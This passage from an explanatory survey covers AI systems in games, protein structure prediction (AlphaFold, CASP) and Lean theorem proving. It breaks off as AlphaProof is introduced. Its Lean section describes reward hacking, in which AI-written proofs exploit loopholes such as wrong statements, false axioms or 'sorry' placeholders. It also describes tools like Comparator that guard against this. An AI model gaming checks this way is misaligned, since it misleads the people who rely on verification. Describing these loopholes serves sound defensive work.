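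In 2017 Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Pluribus later played professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The table lists Pluribus's winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand.

| Experiment | Hands | Big blinds won per 1,000 hands | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One copy against five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
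| Five copies against Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Five copies against Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |

These figures are corrected for some of the luck in the game, but Ferguson's loss could still have been bad luck, and the main result is only about two standard errors above zero. Pluribus came out ahead in both experiments, so it was probably the stronger player. But the main test lasted just 12 days, which gave the professionals little time to find weaknesses in a strategy that never adapted to them.

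### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 time steps for OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five. The program trained by self-play over ten months, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

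The final result alone would have given the program very little guidance about so many decisions, so OpenAI also rewarded it for intermediate achievements, such as collecting resources. Team members chose these rewards using their knowledge of the game, and Berner and colleagues say the rewards were important for successful training.

OpenAI also simplified the game and its controls:

- OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and its opponents had to choose from the same 17.
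- OpenAI removed several items that let a player control more than one unit at a time.
- Hand-written rules decided which items and abilities the heroes bought, and controlled the courier that delivers items.
- The program received everything its team could see as a set of numbers, while a human has to look around the map and click on things. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical human reaction to something seen.

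| Date | Opponents | Result for OpenAI Five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2018 | A team ranked in the top 0.05% of players | Won 2–1 |
| August 2018 | Top players at The International, a major tournament | Lost both games |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 |
| April 2019 | 3,193 teams in public games | Won 7,215, lost 42 |

The choice of heroes mattered a lot. OpenAI reported that the program's loss in the first match came after the audience deliberately picked an awkward set of heroes for it. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), a third party chose the heroes for the two tournament games, which were close for the first 20 to 35 minutes.

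OpenAI opened the program to the public for four days, partly to see whether creative opponents could exploit it. It won 99.4% of its games if the 3,140 that people abandoned count as wins, and still won 99.0% if they are left out.

Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, and one of them won ten in a row. A team with a 1% chance of winning each game would have a one in 10^20 chance of doing that, so this team must have found a real weakness. According to ONE Esports, its players spread out across the map and avoided group fights. They also killed the program's creeps, the small computer-controlled soldiers that walk towards the enemy base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. Their heroes used invisibility to attack buildings and escape. Once the Ancient was exposed, the players used items designed for damaging buildings to destroy it before the program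 could defend it.

This strategy denied OpenAI Five large group battles, which Berner and colleagues note it relied on heavily. The Wire had already reported after the 2018 losses that OpenAI Five's heroes seemed to avoid splitting up.

In GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that beats hand-programmed bots. That seems fair, since only one team managed a long winning streak against the bot. But the public matches lasted only four days, and the ring attack on Go programs went unnoticed for years.

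OpenAI Five was also far from perfect play. OpenAI later trained a new copy from scratch with the final settings, using about a fifth of the computing power. The new copy won more than 98% of its games against the version that had defeated the world champions.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals in private matches, then lost a public game to one of them, Grzegorz Komincz. An earlier version had beaten him five times in a row, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In those matches, AlphaStar played only Protoss, one of the game's three races, and had more favourable conditions than its opponents, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster*.

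AlphaStar began by imitating human games. DeepMind then trained a league of agents, some of which specialised in beating particular others. The league makes training less likely to go in circles, which can happen when one army beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first.

In the final tests in 2019, AlphaStar played all three races and had to view the map through a camera, as people do. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that DeepMind also limited how often it could act, and that a professional player approved the conditions. Without such limits, a program with poor strategy might still win by acting faster and more precisely than any human could.

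DeepMind (2019) reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server and reached Grandmaster level with each race. That is expert but not superhuman play, because some people still ranked higher.

Dota and StarCraft are both in effect two-player zero-sum games, since the five heroes on a Dota team share one goal and almost all their information, so a safe strategy exists for each. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that people had learned to beat the programs for both games with experience, and suggested this may be because neither training method was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

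### Stratego: DeepNash and Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so a program can't plan for every arrangement as Pluribus does for every hand.

DeepMind's program DeepNash therefore used no search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a form of self-play that aims for an approximate Nash equilibrium. The method penalises moving too far from a reference strategy, which reduces the circling, and then repeatedly updates the reference. DeepNash won nearly every game against existing Stratego programs and ranked third among players on the online platform Gravon, behind the best human players, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*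 (2024).

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a Stratego program that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned a bonus for each win or draw. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people at the 2025 world championship.

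Ataraxos uses large, strongly restrained updates early in self-play and smaller, less restrained ones later. A separate network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. During play, the program samples likely arrangements from that network, tests possible moves against each one and uses the results to adjust its strategy for the current turn.

Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, whereas Sokota and colleagues say earlier industrial efforts involved dozens of researchers and millions of dollars of computing. The smaller figure excludes salaries, but the difference is still large. In 2022 Stratego looked like a verifiable game that AI had not mastered despite a serious effort. Progress required a better method, and spending more on the old one might not have helped. Ataraxos still depended on a simulator that could process millions of game updates a second.

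### Cicero and the need for human conventions

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of territory, and each needs allies. They negotiate in private, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. A computer can score the final position exactly, but the score a strategy earns depends on who else is playing.

Driving is similar, in that everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right are both equilibria. A program that practised only with copies of itself could settle on either, drive perfectly in training, and then crash when it met drivers who kept to the other side.

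There is good evidence that this happens in Diplomacy, even without negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that one self-play method was superhuman in the two-player version but did poorly in games with several people, because it hadn't learned the norms that human allies expected. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) found that stopping self-play early generally produced strategies that worked better against models of human players.

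*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out that a program that learned to communicate from scratch with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English. More computing power wouldn't fix this, because nothing in the rules or the score favours English over a private code.

Meta's program Cicero took its conventions from human records. Bakhtin and colleagues used 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included messages, nearly 13 million in total. They trained a language model to write messages that matched a planned set of moves. To choose those moves, Cicero predicted what the other players would do by assuming that each one maximises

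U = u − λ · D(π, τ)

Here *u* is the player's expected score, π is the player's strategy and τ is a strategy that imitates people in the same situation. *D* measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the penalty for departing. As λ shrinks, the predicted play shifts from typical human behaviour to whatever earns the highest score. Cicero used the same idea during self-play to keep its training close to human play.

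In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an online league, where its opponents didn't know they were facing a program. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, so it was very strong but not clearly superhuman. Negotiation lasted only five minutes per turn, which probably helped Cicero. It sometimes contradicted its own plans, and Bakhtin and colleagues think time pressure may have made such mistakes less suspicious.

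Pluribus succeeded at six-player poker without learning from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that this may be because poker offers few chances to cooperate. Diplomacy's rules are easy to simulate, but the behaviour of its human players is not, and self-play can replace human opponents much more easily than human allies.

### Games that still resist

NetHack is a single-player dungeon exploration game displayed in text. A computer can run it quickly and check whether the player has won, yet no published program seems to win it reliably. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has difficulty linking success or failure to earlier actions, because an action can have unexpected consequences far away in the dungeon. People can also take years to master the game.

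NetHack also has no opponent, so an agent can't learn it by playing against a copy of itself. A beginner who plays Go against another beginner wins about half the time, and the two can improve together, but a beginner at NetHack dies and almost never gets the reward for winning.

Researchers therefore use proxies. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trained agents mainly in a version of NetHack built around the in-game score, and also reported a measure of progress based on human games. Neither measure tracks winning exactly, partly because good play can involve going back to earlier levels. NetHack has the fast, objective check that Wei's law requires, but no continuous reward that closely tracks progress towards a win.

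General language models have also been handicapped by seeing little of their past play. BALROG, a set of test games, gives its official NetHack agent only the last 16 observations, although a game can last for thousands of turns. When *PRO-LONG* (2026) gave a coding agent a log of its past play, the agent did significantly better. The log also helped in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover, so low scores in such games may be partly due to agents' limited access to their past play.

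Nobody seems to have published a superhuman program for some longer strategy games either, including the full game of Civilization and Dota 2 with all its heroes. *Compiled Agency* (2026) uses coding agents as game-AI researchers on StarCraft II and Civilization. For Dota 2, OpenAI Five's success with 17 heroes suggests that the main obstacle to the full game is the cost of training.

Contract bridge combines hidden cards with a partnership. Before playing the cards, partners exchange information through bids, and the rules require them to explain to their opponents what their bids mean. Two copies of a program could develop an excellent private code in self-play and still be unable to explain it. In 2022 a program called NooK beat eight world champions, but the contest left out the bidding. Bridge has attracted much less investment than Go or Dota, so AI's failure so far to master the full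 game is weak evidence that bridge is especially hard.

When a program beats the best players of one game using little computing power, it becomes more plausible that people stay ahead at others because researchers have neglected them. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained to play an online war game with hidden information in seven days on four GPUs, using only wins and losses as the reward. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. If that much training was enough, people probably stayed ahead at Generals.io for so long because few researchers had tried to beat them. Difficulty is the better explanation for NetHack, which researchers have used as a benchmark for years, although nobody seems to have spent as much on it as OpenAI spent on Dota.

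## Protein structure: what AlphaFold solved

Unlike chess, Go and Dota, protein structure prediction isn't a closed domain. Nobody can simulate the physics of a typical protein quickly and accurately enough to predict its shape.

Proteins are chains built mostly from 20 kinds of amino acid, and biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its shape includes a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule and lets the iron pick up and release oxygen.

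### Anfinsen's hypothesis and Levinthal's estimate

If Anfinsen's hypothesis is right, structure prediction is the exact mathematical problem of finding the arrangement of atoms with the lowest free energy for a given sequence. But a computer that had tested 10^18 shapes a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of the 10^300 shapes in Levinthal's estimate.

Yet real proteins fold within milliseconds. This mismatch is called Levinthal's paradox. Hassabis infers from it that the energy landscape must guide a protein towards its final shape, which would give a learning system a pattern to find.

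*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes two older approaches. The first simulated the physics, which proved very difficult even for medium-sized proteins because the simulations take too much computation and the models of the forces aren't accurate enough. The second used evidence from evolution. Suppose residue 20 has a positive charge, residue 75 has a negative one, and their attraction holds the protein together. A mutation that reverses the first charge may ruin the protein unless another mutation reverses the second. Across thousands of related proteins from different species, the two positions will therefore tend to change together, which is evidence that they touch even though they are 55 places apart in the chain.

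### An archive of answers and a blind contest

AlphaFold learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank instead of from self-play. Many of the database's roughly 170,000 structures are near-duplicates, and Jumper and colleagues report around 100,000 different proteins.

DeepMind could score millions of training attempts automatically by comparing them with these structures, which other people had already determined by experiment. But the archive covers only proteins that somebody has measured, whereas self-play can produce new scored games for as long as the computers keep running.

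A program that has seen the answers may simply remember them, so the field tests programs in a blind contest called CASP. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to solve, and the organisers release only the sequences. Teams submit predictions, the experimental results arrive over the following months, and independent assessors compare the two (CASP, 2026). Before CASP began in 1994, researchers usually tested their methods on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* warns that this can bias predictions towards the known results even when researchers are careful.

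Checking predictions against experiments is slow. In the 2024 round, CASP16, laboratories supplied 101 targets, while AlphaGo Zero finished that many training games about every five seconds. The check is also slightly noisy, so when a good prediction and an experiment differ slightly, either could be wrong. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the organisers' account of CASP16, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report that the predictions helped an assessor suggest possible improvements to three of the experimental structures.

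### How CASP scores a prediction

CASP's main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, the "global distance test". It uses one carbon atom from the backbone of each residue. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of the right place. The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

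Take a protein of ten residues whose errors are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.3, 1.7, 2.5, 3.6, 6 and 12 Å.

| Distance | Residues within it | Percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Å | 4 | 40% |
| 2 Å | 6 | 60% |
| 4 Å | 8 | 80% |
| 8 Å | 9 | 90% |

The score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4, or 67.5 out of 100. The full procedure also looks for the overlay that gives the highest count at each distance.

A more familiar measure, the root-mean-square deviation (r.m.s.d.), squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root. It is 4.5 Å for the same protein, and the worst residue alone contributes 70% of the squared error. GDT_TS is much less sensitive to such outliers, and moving that residue from 12 Å to 100 Å away wouldn't change the score.

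GDT_TS rises gradually as predictions improve, so it comes close to meeting Wei's condition of a continuous reward. But it ignores the side chains, the parts of each residue that stick out from the backbone and often touch other molecules. A prediction can therefore score well and still be too inaccurate for designing a drug.

### AlphaFold 1 at CASP13

Hassabis says that progress at CASP had been slow for about a decade before 2018, although the contest offered the same kind of check throughout. DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold in CASP13 that year. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, the system used a convolutional neural network to predict the likely distance between each pair of residues and the angles at which the backbone twists. It turned these predictions into a formula for scoring candidate structures, then adjusted a structure step by step to improve its score.

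AlphaFold won the category for proteins without a similar known structure, with a total of 52.8 against 36.6 for the runner-up. Each total is a sum of z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a team was above the average for each target. *VHH Structural Modelling Approaches* notes that Zhang's group won the category for proteins that resembled known ones. DeepMind had the best method for the hardest targets, but its predictions weren't accurate enough to replace experiments.

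### AlphaFold 2, step by step

For CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind built a completely different system. Jumper and colleagues describe how it works.

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for proteins related to the target and lines up their sequences so that matching residues share a column. One of these databases groups more than 2 billion sequences into about 66 million families. The program also searches for measured structures of related proteins, called templates, but it can work without them.

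The network keeps two tables. One holds the aligned sequences. The other, called the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues, and the numbers in each entry describe how the two residues relate. For a protein with 384 residues, this table has 384 × 384, or 147,456, entries.

The Evoformer, a stack of 48 network blocks, repeatedly updates both tables. Patterns in the aligned sequences change the pair entries, and the pair entries affect how the network processes the sequences. Some updates work on triangles of residues. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 Å apart. DeepMind designed these updates so that two sides of a triangle can influence the third, which makes such constraints easier to learn, but it didn't program them in as hard limits.

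The next part of the network, the structure module, turns the tables into positions in space. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece that can move and rotate, and starts with all of them at the same point. The pieces needn't stay joined while they move, so the network can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest of the chain. The module also predicts the angles of the side chains.

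AlphaFold 2 refines its output by feeding it back into the same network several times, a process called recycling. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures, one for each Evoformer block over four passes. The network found the right structure for one bacterial protein within a few blocks, but it kept rearranging the structure of ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, almost to the end.

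**Training.** The main training error compares atom positions as seen from each residue in turn:

error = average over all *i* and *k* of min(|x(i, k) − y(i, k)|, c)

Here *x*(*i*, *k*) is the predicted position of atom *i* in the local coordinate frame of residue *k*, *y*(*i*, *k*) is its measured position in the same frame, and *c* caps the penalty for very large errors. This loss trains the network to place atoms correctly around each residue. It also penalises mirror-image structures, which comparing distances alone would miss. The network must also fill in hidden parts of the aligned sequences, so it learns how residues change together in evolution.

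DeepMind trained AlphaFold partly on its own predictions. It used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 protein sequences whose structures were unknown, and kept the confident predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the Protein Data Bank. The new network was given fewer related sequences for each predicted example, so it couldn't easily reproduce the old network's answers. Training on the predictions considerably improved accuracy, though the design already worked well when trained only on measured structures.

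This was the closest AlphaFold 2 came to self-play, but there was no exact check on its predictions. Nobody had measured the structures of these 356,000 proteins, so a wrong prediction made with high confidence could become a training example.

AlphaFold 2 estimates its own accuracy for each residue on a scale from 0 to 100. In a test on 10,795 protein chains, these estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy, and chains with an estimated accuracy of 90 had an average true accuracy of about 89.

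One of Hassabis's criteria is a clear objective. Anfinsen's hypothesis suggests one, minimising free energy, but DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to match measured structures instead. DeepMind used a physical model of the forces between atoms only at the end, to remove impossible bond lengths and overlapping atoms, and this step didn't make the predictions more accurate.

### Checking a prediction without an experiment

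Most users of AlphaFold have no measured structure to compare with its prediction, so the confidence score is their only quick check. CASP16 tested how well such estimates work. For each target, one group supplied about 8,040 predictions, and other groups tried to pick the best. On a scale from 0 to 1, choosing by AlphaFold 2's own confidence typically gave a structure 0.02 worse than the best available, compared with about 0.05 worse for the best independent methods.

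Physics provides a much weaker check. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested 12 general-purpose coding agents on predicting CASP16 structures without specialised neural networks. When an agent had made two attempts at a protein, standard energy calculations picked the more accurate one barely more often than chance. Minimising free energy is a precise goal, but current formulas for it don't reliably identify accurate structures.

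The best agent's average GDT_TS was 56.9 with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without them. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 when a similar structure was available, but scored less than half as much when a search found none. OpenAI also acknowledges in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that predicting a complete structure is still a clear weakness of these models. Predicting structures well still depends on systems built for the task and trained on its data.

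### The CASP14 results

| CASP14 measure | AlphaFold 2 | Best rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median backbone error | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error over all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| CASP ranking score | 244.0 | 92.1 |

The first two rows come from Jumper and colleagues, who left out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each protein and acknowledge that these sometimes contain real mistakes. The ranking scores, based on GDT_TS, come from *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. The median GDT_TS of the best prediction for each target, from any team, was above 90.

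AlphaFold 2 met Hassabis's 1 Å threshold for the backbone but not for all atoms, and only in the median case. It was still an enormous advance, and it extended beyond the 87 protein domains (compact sections of a protein) in the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested the system on 3,144 protein chains that were added to the archive after the system's training data ended and didn't closely resemble anything in that data. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å, higher than in the contest partly because these were whole chains, where a small mistake in how two domains fit together can move many residues.

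The tests revealed two main weaknesses. Accuracy fell substantially when the program found fewer than about 30 related sequences, though having more than 100 improved it only slightly. The program was also much less accurate for proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with different proteins, because a single sequence leaves out much of what determines that shape.

### What AlphaFold 3 changed

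Proteins function mostly by attaching to other molecules. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the joint structure of proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. It replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from randomly placed atoms and moves them into a plausible arrangement over many steps. Because this method places individual atoms, it can handle molecules that aren't made of amino acids.

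AlphaFold 3 improved little on AlphaFold 2 for single proteins. In CASP16, its median score was about the same as that of a public version of AlphaFold 2, but its average was higher because fewer of its predictions were badly wrong. It scored more than 10 GDT_TS points higher on seven targets. Three of those were viral proteins, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 3 may depend less on finding many related sequences.

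DeepMind at first kept the trained weights secret, and it still decides who may download them for non-commercial use. According to Understanding AI, drug companies have helped fund an open alternative, OpenFold, partly because they didn't want to depend on Google.

### Folding, movement and mutations

Jumper and colleagues claimed to have solved only the "structure prediction component" of the protein folding problem. Another part, the subject of Levinthal's paradox, is how a chain reaches its final shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape, but its intermediate structures don't show how a protein folds, because its residues start at a single point and move without staying joined, which no real protein could do.

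Many proteins also have more than one working shape, and some regions have no stable shape unless they attach to something. Anfinsen's original statement of the problem assumed that each sequence has one functional shape. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, but that structure may be only one of several that matter.

CASP16 included ten targets that each had several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five partial successes, but only one produced an accurate structure for a previously unseen shape. That target had distant relatives in the archive. In another test, teams predicted the range of positions taken by a flexible link between two parts of a bacterial protein. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental measurement.

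These predictions are also harder to check. For one piece of RNA from HIV, experiments had found two shapes, and the closest prediction lay between them. That prediction may have been wrong, or it may have been a real shape that the experiments had missed. Experiments can confirm that a shape exists much more easily than they can show that no others do, so they can't verify predictions of movement as fully as predictions of a single structure.

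Predicting what a mutation does is a different problem. A mutation can make a protein less stable, or change what it attaches to, without altering its overall shape much. AlphaFold 2 may also miss changes in shape, because replacing one residue in the target leaves the thousands of related sequences unchanged. In CASP15, several groups did predict a rearrangement caused by a single mutation. But DeepMind treated predicting the effects of mutations as a separate project, and Hassabis's lecture lists that project separately from AlphaFold.

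### Binding: drugs and antibodies

For complexes of two or more proteins, CASP scores how well a prediction identifies the residues that touch. Scores were much higher in CASP15 than in CASP14, after teams applied AlphaFold's methods to complexes. In CASP16 the median score was about 0.8 out of 1. If false and missed contacts are equally common, about a fifth of the predicted contacts are wrong and about a fifth of the real ones are missing.

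It is much harder to predict how antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise viruses and other targets, bind to those targets. Most proteins that form lasting partnerships have evolved together, leaving traces in their sequences that AlphaFold can use, but an antibody and its target have no such shared history. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the protein complexes were highly challenging, especially those with antibodies, and that each group predicted only about a quarter of these correctly. The most successful group on antibodies combined an older physics-based method with many runs of AlphaFold, but its results were still poor for three of eight antibody complexes.

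The company Geodesic Intelligence has since claimed that its NovaAtom-Lite model succeeded on 79% of antibody tests, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3, according to DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ*. A blind contest would be a better test than the company's own figures.

Predicting how a small molecule, such as a possible drug, binds to a protein involves predicting both where it sits and how strongly it binds. Drug companies gave CASP16 more than 200 unpublished structures that could be used to test predictions of position. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran for comparison, beat every team, with a median error of just over 1 Å. Researchers usually count anything below 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think chemists would need about 1 Å, and roughly half of the predictions meet that standard. The proteins were well-known drug targets with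 similar structures already in the archive, and an earlier study had found that accuracy drops sharply for new combinations of protein and molecule.

Predictions of binding strength were much worse. CASP measured them by Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of molecules:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The teams scored 0.42, which means they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers then gave them the measured structures and asked them to try again, but their predictions didn't improve. Even a perfect structure predictor would therefore not have solved this problem.

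### RNA and the importance of data

RNA is the most informative comparison for the wider claim about verifiable problems. Like a protein, an RNA molecule is a chain with a known sequence that can fold into a particular shape. CASP checks RNA predictions against experiments in the same way and can use the same GDT_TS score. Yet on 42 RNA targets in CASP16, deep learning was no better than traditional methods, and nearly all predictions were poor when no similar structure was available. Programs usually got the standard base pairs that form double helices right, but not the unusual pairs. The closest prediction for one target missed all six of its unusual pairs and added one that didn't exist.

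Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably the shortage of RNA structures to learn from. The Protein Data Bank released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. RNA's chemistry may also make the problem harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. Still, a precise question and a trusted way to check answers were not enough to repeat AlphaFold 2's success with RNA within four years, even though researchers could copy its methods.

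An experiment with small molecules also suggests that accuracy depends on training data. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that five drug companies trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 of their private structures. The share of highly accurate predictions rose from about a third to more than half on a test set of 1,056 structures. The work has not been peer reviewed, and outside researchers can't freely test the model.

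### The 2026 contest

CASP's organisers wrote that the 2024 results suggested a "performance plateau", and they designed CASP17 around areas where deep learning had yet to succeed. CASP17 has separate categories for antibodies and other immune proteins, small molecules, RNA and DNA, and molecules with several shapes. The protein category focuses on difficult cases, such as very large proteins and those with few known relatives. Lower average scores than in 2024 wouldn't show that programs had got worse, because the organisers chose harder targets.

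Predictions closed in September 2026. 毛 and 杨 (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best result. The report relies on information from the supercomputer centre itself and gives only rankings. A team can come first with poor predictions if everyone else's are worse, so the rankings don't show whether the plateau has ended.

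### Was the problem solved?

In 2020 CASP's organisers judged that AlphaFold 2 had solved the problem, and that verdict has held up well for CASP's original task, predicting the shape of a single protein. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that, for every target, at least one team had predicted the right overall fold. The best scores have barely changed since 2022, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that most predictions are already as close to the measured structure as experimental error allows. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, agree that backbone predictions have barely any room for improvement.

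But specialists now usually qualify the word "solved". Kryshtafovych and colleagues, including CASP's founder John Moult, write that AlphaFold 2 "largely solved" the structures of single proteins. The CASP16 assessors for single proteins use "nearly solved" only for the fold of a single domain. They still found errors in irregular regions, in shortened sequences and where contact with another chain changes a protein's shape. The assessors for small molecules call the folding problem "at least partly solved".

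These descriptions conflict less than they seem to because some define the problem more broadly than others. Critics are right that the 2020 verdict is false if "protein folding" includes how a chain folds, how it moves and what it binds to. If the term means only predicting the usual shape of one chain, the remaining failures are too few to overturn the verdict, though they still matter to biologists studying those proteins. Of the 21 CASP16 targets for which even the best prediction scored below 90, 18 came from proteins with at least 500 residues, so the verdict is best supported for small and medium-sized proteins.

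## Mathematics: proofs and answers that can be checked

A computer can often check a mathematical proof within minutes if someone writes it out in enough detail, while biologists can wait months for an experiment to test a protein prediction. Mathematics is therefore the best test outside games of whether AI solves problems that are easy to check, and the evidence changed a great deal during 2026.

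### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually publish proofs in prose, leave out steps that other experts can fill in, and rely on referees to find mistakes. This works badly for very long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to have a computer check every step, and it finished in 2014.

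A formal proof, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it, is one that somebody has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking. Most of the recent AI work uses Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs. Here is a complete Lean proof that if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*:

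```
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a = b) (h2 : b = c) : a = c := by
  rw [h1]
  exact h2
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces three whole numbers and two assumptions, and ends with the goal, *a* = *c*. The command `rw [h1]` uses the first assumption to replace *a* with *b*, so the goal becomes *b* = *c*. This new goal is the second assumption, so `exact h2` finishes the proof. If the last line were `exact h1`, Lean would report an error, because *a* = *b* is not the remaining goal.

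These commands are shorthand. A large part of Lean, the elaborator, expands them into a long chain of elementary steps, and a much smaller part, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules. Mistakes in the elaborator do little harm because the kernel checks its output. A mistake in the kernel is more serious, and Lean's developers found one in 2026. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

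Because checking a proof is mechanical, a computer could in principle check every candidate, shortest first, and eventually find any proof that exists. But with only ten choices at each step, there are 10^50 candidates of 50 steps, far too many to try.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code. It can't confirm that this statement is the one people care about. The following code seems to prove that there are infinitely many primes:

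```
theorem infinitely_many_primes : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ p : Nat, Nat.Prime p := by
  intro n
  exact ⟨2, Nat.prime_two⟩
```

The statement means that for every number *n* there is a prime *p*. The proof uses 2 for every *n*, and Lean accepts it. A correct version would also require *p* to be larger than *n*. Lean treats the theorem's name as a label, so the name doesn't affect the check.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* describes other ways to go wrong, such as redefining the whole numbers so that a famous theorem becomes easy, or adding a false axiom. Programmers can also write `sorry`, a placeholder that stands in for any missing proof. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, which exposes placeholders and extra assumptions. But a person who understands both Lean and the mathematics has to check the statement. For some famous problems, experts have already done this and put the statement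 in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

These loopholes matter more when AI writes the code, because it can exploit them through reward hacking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, recommends testing AI-written proofs before trusting them. A program called Comparator automates much of this testing. It starts from a trusted copy of the statement, which somebody still has to check is right, and accepts only a proof of that exact statement, with the same definitions and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

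Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom discuss an earlier project that ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems, but it unambiguously solved only four of the problems. For one of the other three, the agent disproved the statement under one definition of "density" and proved it under another, and the question remains open under a third.

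### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game, and combines learning with tree search much as AlphaZero does. A position is the list of goals still to prove, a move is a Lean command, and the program wins when no goals remain. Since the number of possible commands is unlimited, a language model proposes the moves. The training loop has four steps:

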